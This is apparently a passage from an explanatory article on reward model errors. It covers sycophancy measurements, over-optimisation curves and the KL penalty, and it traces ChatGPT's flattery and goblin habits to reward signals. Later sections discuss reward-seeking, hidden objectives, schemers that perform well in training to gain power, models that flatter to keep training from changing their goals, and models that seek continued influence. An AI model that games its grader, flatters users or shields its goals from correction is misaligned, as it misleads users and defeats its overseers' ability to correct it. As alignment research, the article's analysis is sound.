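To measure the gap in practice, they used factual questions from the sycophancy test set released by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

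On most prompts, the three reward models scored corrections higher on average, but on roughly 30–40% they scored the agreeing answers higher. That share was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers then tested whether the measured gap predicts behaviour. They applied best-of-N to a supervised version of Llama 3 8B, which had not written any of the scored answers. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theorem predicts. A version of the same model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised one.

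That last result is consistent with most prompts favouring correction, because the overall change depends on the average covariance across prompts, not on how many favour each side. A minority of prompts can outweigh the rest if their score gaps are large or if the starting model's responses to them are often split between agreeing and correcting. The balanced samples of 64 and 64 cannot reveal that split, because they don't show how often the model would have agreed without instructions. The PPO comparison also uses only one pair of public checkpoints, so it shows the direction of the change but doesn't link it to the measured gaps.

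The 30–40% figure also has a weakness. An instruction to support the user changes an answer's tone as well as its content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. The best-of-N result is stronger evidence because the supervised model wrote those answers without being told which side to take.

### Over-optimisation

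A behaviour can become more common without making answers worse. Whether users lose out depends on the true reward. Researchers usually find that, as training continues, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward rises, levels off and then falls. They call this over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

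Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provided the classic measurements. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

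They expressed the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With constants a and b fitted to the data, and a starting reward of zero, the curves were

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d).

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. This form was chosen using data up to N = 1,000 and still held when tested up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the decline set in more slowly. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

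Random error alone would not make the true reward peak and then fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a fixed share of each gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in true reward, so the true reward keeps rising. That share is the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy, which is half if the true reward and the noise have equal variance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

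*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same peak when it applied best-of-N to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. Accuracy first rose with N and then fell. When the same system lowered the scores of answers it rated as unusual, accuracy kept improving as N grew, which fits Gao and colleagues' explanation.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the curves to include the amount of preference data. In its theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Beyond K ≈ log M, further drift brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. The paper tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing M from 600 to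 300,000. The peak gold reward followed √log M closely. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M gave an R² of 0.992, although log M fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571).

If the law holds, collecting 500 times as many comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. But Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a model, and they used a reward model instead of people.

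*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this rise and fall as one of four possible patterns. The true reward may also improve steadily, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper compares best-of-N to an auction in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The more answers are compared, the more likely the winning answer's score is an overestimate.

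Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true reward can change direction at most once as N grows. The theorem's conditions seem too weak to guarantee this. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom half of the reward model's ranking and for those between the 99.8th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward is then 0.5^N + 0.999^N − 0.998^N. It falls from 0.50 at N = 1 to 0.04 at N = 5, rises to 0.25 at N = 700 and then falls towards zero. Few reward models are likely to be this erratic, but a developer who has seen the true reward fall and recover cannot assume that it won't fall again.

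True quality can also stay the same while the score rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an experiment by Wahi (2026) that optimised a prompt rather than a model's weights. One change to the prompt, which copied vocabulary from the reference explanations, raised the measured agreement between the model's explanations and the references from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model became no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

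Better graders do not reliably avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that, on validation tasks, generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict consistently beat versions that answer directly. The advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a policy trains against the reward models.

### Behaviour that training rarely finds

A reward model can contain an error that no policy exploits, because reinforcement learning only reinforces answers that the policy writes. The formula for the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, however high its score. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a training run samples a limited number of answers and can miss rare ones. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers and stays that rare, a run that samples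 500,000 answers has a 61% chance of never producing it.

To be reinforced, a behaviour must also appear alongside answers that lack it. Under GRPO, a group in which no answer flatters the user provides no information about flattery. With eight answers per group, a behaviour that occurs in 5% of answers appears at least once in 34% of groups, but one that occurs in 0.1% of answers appears in only 0.8% of groups.

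A rewarded behaviour can stay barely noticeable for a long time and then spread quickly. Shapira and colleagues show that as optimisation pressure (1/β) increases, a behaviour's frequency changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. For a yes-or-no behaviour with frequency p and a constant score gap, this rate is p(1 − p) times the gap. Growth is therefore about five times as fast at a frequency of 50% as at 5%, and it slows again as the behaviour becomes nearly universal.

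Best-of-N is more restricted than reinforcement learning because it only picks from what the starting model writes, so it can multiply a behaviour's frequency by at most N. Gao and colleagues observe that it searches very close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one and can carry the policy much further. Training can reach a very unlikely behaviour in stages, but each stage generally has to score better than the one before. The triple spaces that Skywork-V2-8B rewards would be hard to reach this way. Wang and colleagues' search found them by way of typing errors and repeated words, which lowered the score. A policy in training would learn to avoid those errors and repetitions, and would probably never discover that extra spaces raise the score.

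The starting model therefore helps determine which errors become habits, and two policies trained with the same reward model may pick up different ones. This is an inference from the mathematics. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the score gap predicts the direction of change, but not how the result depends on the starting frequency.

### What the KL penalty does

The KL penalty limits how far a policy drifts, but it does not change which answers score well. For any finite β, exp(δ/β) is greater than 1 whenever δ is positive, so a rewarded behaviour still becomes more common. The penalty also applies to any shift in probabilities, whether the shift makes answers more accurate or more flattering.

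The KL penalty for a simple habit can be tiny. If a model goes from flattering users in 5% of answers to flattering them in every answer, and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is log(1/0.05), or about 3. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.06 points per answer. If flattery adds 1 point to an answer's reward, the average reward rises by 0.95. A developer could raise β to make the habit less rewarding, but this would also suppress every useful change of similar value.

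Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by varying its strength in reinforcement learning. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping the run early. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so the penalty could be more useful under other settings.

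In a recent run by Lamparth and colleagues, a penalty of β = 0.02 did not prevent an unwanted change. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for 600 steps with the Llama-based Skywork reward model. When they deducted points for length, the answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, even though Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model gives hedged answers lower scores. The scoring error therefore produced no visible habit on its own, but may have contributed to one when length was also penalised.

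## Two reward-driven habits traced in ChatGPT

Commercial developers rarely publish what their reward signals favour, so outsiders can seldom trace a chatbot's habit to its source. OpenAI, however, has publicly attributed two of ChatGPT's habits to reward signals. One was a burst of flattery in April 2025, and the other was the habit of mentioning goblins, which grew over several model releases. OpenAI's evidence about the goblins is much more detailed.

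### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that the chatbot was flattering them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also led the chatbot to validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions.

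OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. The company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had pushed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the longer post, published on 2 May, OpenAI explains that it trains ChatGPT's models with many reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

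The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

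Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI published no numbers, but an example with invented ones illustrates how the changes could still reward flattery when combined. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 2. If user feedback has 10% of the total weight, flattery lowers the score by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. After one change raises that weight to 20%, flattery still lowers the score by 0.4 points. Three such changes together raise the weight to 40%, and flattery then raises the score by 0.2 points.

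Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its answers before reinforcement learning, and the KL penalty weight β is 0.25. At the optimum, the original grader weights would reduce flattery to 0.3% of answers. Any one of the three changes would raise this to 1%, which a tester might easily miss, but all three together would raise it to 10.5%. The increase comes entirely from the changed weights, because the two graders still score flattery exactly as before.

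### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs automatic evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also tests for safety, mostly looking for direct harm by malicious users, and has experts try the model by hand. Finally, it gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their reactions with those of other users.

The GPT-4o update generally did well on automatic evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

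The A/B test was a poor check on this error. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the chatbot. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a version that had learned to earn thumbs-up would do well. Four employees told the Times that users preferred this version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

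Later research makes the result less surprising. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, review three experiments with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated their behaviour made some participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more. The same review describes a study that finetuned five language models to sound warmer. Their error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks held up. A serious rise in sycophancy can therefore occur even when user ratings and benchmark scores are good.

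In the hands-on checks, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as flagging a problem. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user tests, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

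### The rollback

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

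The restored version, from late March, also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was referring partly to this version when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

A reward signal introduced in April cannot have caused flattery in a version released in March, which complicates the company's explanation. It is also unclear how new the signal was. The first post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of training ChatGPT's models, whereas the second describes an additional reward signal that arrived with the update. Both could be true if OpenAI had already been using the feedback in some other way, but neither post explains this.

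OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unwanted personality changes as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came only from testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several default personalities. A later personality feature included an option called "Nerdy", and training for that option produced the second habit.

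### Goblins and gremlins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, and it did not find them especially alarming at the time.

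Typical phrases included "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). A count of either word would miss another phrase, "Tragic little digital swamp creature".

Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. Users who chose the Nerdy personality received answers written under a system prompt that asked the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to puncture pretension with playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The remaining 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions. Mentions per response were therefore

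(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

That ratio alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible. The prompt's instruction to use playful language would produce some creature metaphors without any training, as OpenAI acknowledges. People who select a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games, where goblins are common. To test whether training had an effect, OpenAI needed to look at the scores.

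For each reinforcement learning task, OpenAI used Codex, its AI coding tool, to compare the model's answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but there must have been at least 21 for the share to round to 76.2%. If there were 21, the signal favoured creature words in 16. Assuming the datasets are independent, a signal with no preference would favour creature words in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. The chance of a coincidence is somewhat higher than that, because OpenAI picked out this signal after comparing it with others, and it doesn't say how many. However, the concentration of goblins in Nerdy answers had already made this signal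 the obvious one to suspect.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the signal rewarded the word "goblin" itself or the playfulness of the answers containing it. Those answers may have been more playful throughout, in which case the signal was working as intended. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the answer, but it does not report doing so. The habit could grow either way, because a word that doesn't raise the score can still spread if it appears in high-scoring answers.

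### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit spread beyond those answers, it tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred to answers written without the prompt.

As a hypothetical example, if 1 in 100 Nerdy answers mentioned a goblin, a ratio of 78 would mean that 1 in 7,800 other answers did. Doubling both rates would give 1 in 50 and 1 in 3,900. Any one user would barely notice the increase in other answers, but because ChatGPT writes 39 of them for every Nerdy one, they would account for a third of the additional mentions.

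Transfer is possible because the same network writes answers with and without the Nerdy prompt. When training makes "goblin" more likely after that prompt, it changes parameters that the model also uses without it. If training raised the word's log-probability by the same amount everywhere, the word's frequency would grow by the same factor in every context, as long as it stayed rare. That would match what OpenAI observed, although the company does not propose a specific mechanism.

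Little in the training would have counteracted the spread. A grader for ordinary answers would not have discouraged goblin mentions if they didn't affect its scores. A KL penalty would hardly have helped either, because going from 1 mention in 7,800 answers to 1 in 3,900 adds only about 0.00005 to the KL divergence, if nothing else about the answers changes.

The evidence for transfer would be stronger if OpenAI had also trained a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward. Large chatbots are trained on many tasks and signals, and something else in training might have made creature words more common under both prompts. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

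### The loop through finetuning data

A second route carried the habit from one model to the next. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised finetuning. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more frequent in the answers that the model writes during training.
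4. Developers use some of those answers as finetuning examples.
5. The model trained on the examples uses the word more readily.

The last two steps don't require a reward, because in supervised finetuning a model learns the incidental words in each example along with the rest. A developer who removes the faulty reward signal but keeps training on the old examples will still teach the model the habit.

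A model that perfectly imitated its training examples would use a word as often, on average, as the examples do, but it could still use the word in new contexts. Suppose developers collect answers in the same proportions as ChatGPT's traffic, with 2.5% of them Nerdy, and then drop the Nerdy prompt from the examples. A model that perfectly imitated these examples would mention goblins in its ordinary answers about 2.9 times as often as before. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the original prompts, so this calculation shows only that the effect could be substantial. A higher starting frequency also gives the next round of reinforcement learning more examples of the word to reward.

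In an independent experiment, such data strongly affected a model's answers. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, deliberately added a trait they called "Goblin Weave" to the training data for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They first rewrote the answers to 5% of the supervised finetuning prompts to include goblins. They then created new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts used in direct preference optimisation, with goblins in the chosen answer and a neutral text as the rejected one. After training, the model discussed goblins in 50% of its answers to one suite of test questions.

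This is ten times the share of altered prompts, so the model did far more than copy the frequency in its data. The experiment does not isolate the effect of reusing answers, because the preference pairs rewarded goblins directly, and much more consistently than OpenAI's Nerdy signal seems to have. It does support the claim that a small fraction of the data can produce a conspicuous habit. Bhalla and colleagues also had to plant their traits during supervised finetuning, because the original model lacked some of them. They argue that preference training alone will almost certainly fail to teach a behaviour that is too rare at the start, at least without damaging other abilities. The finetuning examples in OpenAI's loop could have removed that obstacle for each new model.

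### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring the personality would have reduced mentions even if the model itself had not changed. If former Nerdy users then got answers like everyone else's, mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds, based on the figures above. The model would still have had a raised tendency to mention goblins in ordinary answers.

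OpenAI then removed the reward signal that favoured creature words and filtered training data containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A search of its supervised finetuning data found many examples containing the two words. The search also showed that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were tics of the same kind, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

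These examples fit the loop well, but they may not fully explain the habit. OpenAI does not say whether it also used the Nerdy reward while training GPT-5.5, or how much filtering out the examples in time would have reduced the habit.

OpenAI employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. The model was already trained, so the company added a line to the tool's prompt telling the model not to mention goblins, the other listed animals or any other creature unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The line became public when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* notes that the line appeared there twice. Wired reported on it on Tuesday 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day, along with a command for users who wanted to remove the line.

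### Detection and proof

Routine measurements did not reveal either habit. Testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o before its release, and users confirmed it within hours. The goblin investigation started after users complained about overfamiliarity, a slightly different problem, and it depended on one researcher's suggestion to count two odd words. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with ordinary bugs, which tend to show up as a failed evaluation or a sudden jump in a training metric.

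OpenAI reversed the April update within days, but took about five months to get from its first count of goblins to a published explanation. The flattery increased suddenly and annoyed many people, while the goblins increased gradually and a single one did no harm. The flattery drew the faster response even though it was harder to measure. A simple search finds goblins once somebody suspects the word, but Wu and colleagues stress that sycophancy requires a different kind of evidence, because a judge has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

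The short timeline for the flattery may also understate how long OpenAI took to respond. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If these people's conversations with ChatGPT were early signs of the same tendency, more than a month passed before OpenAI acted on it.

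The cause of the goblin habit is better established. OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated under one prompt and that a reward signal for that prompt favoured the words. It also watched the words spread during training and found them in the next model's data. These observations support one another, but OpenAI has not reported repeating the training without the signal, which would be the decisive test.

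The company's explanation for GPT-4o is plausible, but it has published no measurements to support it. It calls its account an "early assessment" and says each of the changes "may have played a part". The rollback reversed all of the changes at once, so it could not show which of them were responsible. The employees who spoke to the Times were more definite, and said the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

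Almost everything known about the two cases comes from OpenAI. The Times interviews are an important exception, but they rely on people who worked there. Other coverage, such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, largely repeats the company's figures, so it does not independently confirm them. Outsiders cannot inspect the reward signals or rerun the training.

### Habits without a demonstrated objective

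Some commentators describe these cases in terms of goals. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode uses a definition of sycophancy in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. The essay *the goblins are the paperclips*, posted on the forum LessWrong, compares the creature metaphors to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that causes a catastrophe by pursuing paperclip production. It argues that the same basic dynamic has now appeared in a real product, but grants that Bostrom's catastrophe also requires autonomous goals and a drive to acquire resources.

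Neither case shows that a model had an objective, since OpenAI reports no test of whether either habit changed when the model learned of new grading criteria. The goblins suggest that it did not, because a model trying to earn the Nerdy reward would have had no reason to put creatures into coding advice, where that reward did not apply. A habit that training had tied too loosely to its original context would be expected to spread in this way. The flattery is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not say that it limited the user-feedback signal to particular prompts. If the signal was not limited, a habit and an objective could have produced the same answers.

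There is no evidence of concealment either. The goblins were visible in ChatGPT's answers, and neither investigation, as OpenAI describes it, involved asking a model why it behaved as it did. OpenAI called GPT-4o's answers "disingenuous", but it based that description on the answers themselves and has published nothing to show that the model privately thought less of the soggy cereal cafe than it said.

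## From separate habits to a single objective

ChatGPT's flattery and its references to goblins may have been unrelated habits, and OpenAI's evidence doesn't require a deeper connection. But a reward model can have many errors, and a policy trained against it may exploit several at once. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, pads its answers and overuses bold type, and its reward model overvalues all three. At least three explanations fit this behaviour, and they lead to different predictions about what the chatbot will do in situations its training didn't cover.

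### Three explanations for the same behaviour

The simplest explanation is that the chatbot has three separate habits, connected only by the reward model that overvalued them all. If so, a developer could remove one and leave the other two.

The chatbot might instead have acquired a broad trait, such as eagerness to please, that affects its behavior in different ways. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect such traits. In its account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that answer. This would explain why models finetuned to write insecure code began expressing a desire to harm people. When the finetuning prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the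 models did not become malicious, because the same code was then evidence only that the Assistant followed instructions. By the same logic, rewarding empty compliments could make the Assistant more ingratiating in general.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a way to extract the patterns of activity in a network that represent character traits, including sycophancy. A network can therefore represent sycophancy as a single trait, but this doesn't show that a faulty reward model teaches flattery by strengthening that trait.

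The remaining possibility is that the chatbot is reward-seeking, meaning that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. It flatters, pads its answers and uses bold type because it has learned that graders favour these habits, and it would drop any that it learned they did not favour. If it also pursues the grader's approval in new situations, does not disclose this, and was not meant to do it, it has a hidden objective.

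| Explanation | The model meets an error it never trained on | The model learns that the grader's preferences have changed | Nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | Ignores it, unless it closely resembles a familiar one | Carries on until further training changes the habits | Carries on |
| Broad trait (eagerness to please) | Exploits it if it fits the trait | Carries on, unless the news also changes what would please the user | Carries on |
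| Reward-seeking | Exploits it if it knows or can guess that the grader favours it | Switches to the new preferences | May stop, if it is sure that nobody is grading |

If a model exploits a new reward-model error, that can be evidence against separate habits, but it doesn't always show whether the model is eager to please or reward-seeking. Either kind of model would offer exaggerated reassurance to an anxious user. Odd errors, such as the preference for triple spaces found in Skywork-V2-8B, are more useful because a desire to please users wouldn't explain why a model used triple spaces. However, a reward-seeking model can exploit an odd error only if it has information about that error, so a model that ignores one may still be reward-seeking.

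The most direct test is to change what the model believes about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does this with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented texts until it believes a chosen claim. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please different authorities: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They gave the model tasks in which the three authorities wanted different things and told it to act for one of them. They kept the runs in which the model did what that authority wanted, rewrote the reasoning to present pleasing the authority as the model's own aim, and finetuned on the results. A sound test should identify which authority each model aims to please, and so distinguish a model that wants to please users from one that wants to please the grader.

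Removing the grader is less informative, because a model that behaves the same when nobody is grading may have either a habit or an objective. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* acknowledges that it is unclear how a reward-seeking model would behave once developers deploy it. The model might well act as though it were still in training, because it cannot rule that out. If it cares only about reward, even a 1% chance that a conversation will count towards training is enough reason to keep flattering users.

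A single model could also partly fit all three explanations. It might have some isolated habits, be generally ingratiating and occasionally reason about its grader.

### Does training produce reward-seeking?

An influential argument from 2022 holds that reinforcement learning does not, by default, produce models that aim at reward. In the simplest algorithms, the update after each answer is

change in parameters ∝ A(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

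Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of parameter change that most increases the log-probability of the answer y, and A(x,y) is the amount by which the answer's score exceeds the average. The score only determines how strongly training reinforces whatever computation produced the answer, and the policy never receives it as input. For example, suppose a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. If its network was computing something like "there is rubbish, so pick it up", training strengthens that computation rather than a desire for reward.

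The main reply is that language models know about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Their pretraining data includes many texts about AI systems and how developers train them, so a policy may sometimes reason about what a grader would score highly. If the resulting answers score well, the same update strengthens that reasoning. The person who first made the argument has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a model that primarily pursues its reward signal. A network can also learn to plan within its own computation even if the algorithm that trains it does no planning, so the simplicity of the update rule does not rule out reward-seeking.

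According to the 2022 argument, training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as much as it selects for reward itself. If a robot earns reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. This is a reply to people who expect reward-seeking, who often argue that training should produce policies that want high reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people use contraception, so selecting for an outcome doesn't always produce agents that pursue it.

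In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a "training gamer" if it understands how developers are training it and optimises for reward on the episode, roughly the stretch of behaviour that a reward covers. He agrees that reinforcement learning need not produce such a model, but he thinks there is reason to take the possibility seriously. A goal that only correlates with reward will usually conflict with it in some situation, and training can then correct the goal. Suppose a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins in an environment with no other gold objects. It may learn to pursue gold objects in general. If it is then placed among gold cupcakes, it will collect those and score badly, and training will change it. A model that pursues reward would not make this mistake, so it has an advantage when training covers a wide range of situations.

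That advantage may be small for flattery. The correction only works if the substitute goal earns less reward in some training situations, and a reward model that overvalues compliments everywhere never penalises the habit of giving them. The habit and the objective would then earn the same reward throughout training.

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with a subset of training gamers he calls schemers, which perform well in training in order to gain power later. He estimates a probability of about 25% that training a highly capable, goal-directed model with ordinary methods would produce one. This estimate doesn't cover models that simply want a high score. But he thinks careless human feedback is likely to make advanced models misrepresent how well their aims match what people want, because such feedback rewards the pretence.

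According to the 2022 argument, most goals also give a model a reason not to pursue its reward signal. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would avoid taking control of its own reward, because the resulting training might make it stop caring about rubbish. This reasoning applies better to tampering with a reward mechanism than to flattering a reward model. A model can give insincere compliments without access to the mechanism, and doing so may even protect its other goals if low scores would lead training to change them.

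### What training can select

Both sides accept that high reward alone does not determine a model's motives. Mallen and Shlegeris build on this in what they call the behavioral selection model, which asks which patterns of thought lead to actions that help those same patterns survive training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes three kinds of pattern that would do well:

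- "Fitness-seekers" aim at influence over the deployed model's behaviour, or at something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want the same influence as a means to long-term power.
- "Kludges" are collections of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour, such as saying sycophantic things to users.

In the ideal case, all three produce the same behaviour in training. Separate habits most resemble a kludge of motives, and a trait such as eagerness to please could be one of its larger parts. When circumstances change, a model with such a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently, whereas a capable reward-seeking model has an incentive to find new ways to raise its score.

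Redwood Research gives two reasons why training might produce fitness-seeking rather than a long list of separate motives. A single goal that applies in every context is reinforced in every context, and it may also be simpler for a network to represent. Scheming shares this simplicity but requires an extra reasoning step to check whether good performance still serves the long-term goal. If that check never changes what the model does during training, it may gradually disappear.

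But the goal of pleasing a grader does little by itself to simplify a policy. To score well in mathematics, a model with that goal still has to learn mathematics, and to exploit a reward model, it still has to learn what that reward model overvalues. If it has to learn almost everything in the kludge of separate habits anyway, simplicity gives the general goal only a slight advantage.

Reward is only one possible goal of this kind. Redwood Research describes models that would instead seek continued influence, even if that meant getting less reward. Suppose a chatbot believes that its grader likes mentions of goblins, but that user complaints about them will lead the developer to withdraw the chatbot. It would keep mentioning goblins if it sought reward but stop if it sought influence. A model that doesn't follow its grader's every preference could therefore still have another hidden objective.

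### When a general strategy beats local skill

*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of the competition between reward-seeking and narrower skills. In each training environment, meaning a type of task, the policy reasons about reward with probability p. Its expected reward is

p · s + (1 − p) · l,

where s is the average reward when it reasons about reward and l is the average when it relies on local skill. If s is greater than l, reward-seeking grows. Meanwhile, the policy becomes better at the task in the ordinary way, so l rises and the advantage may disappear before reward-seeking has become common.

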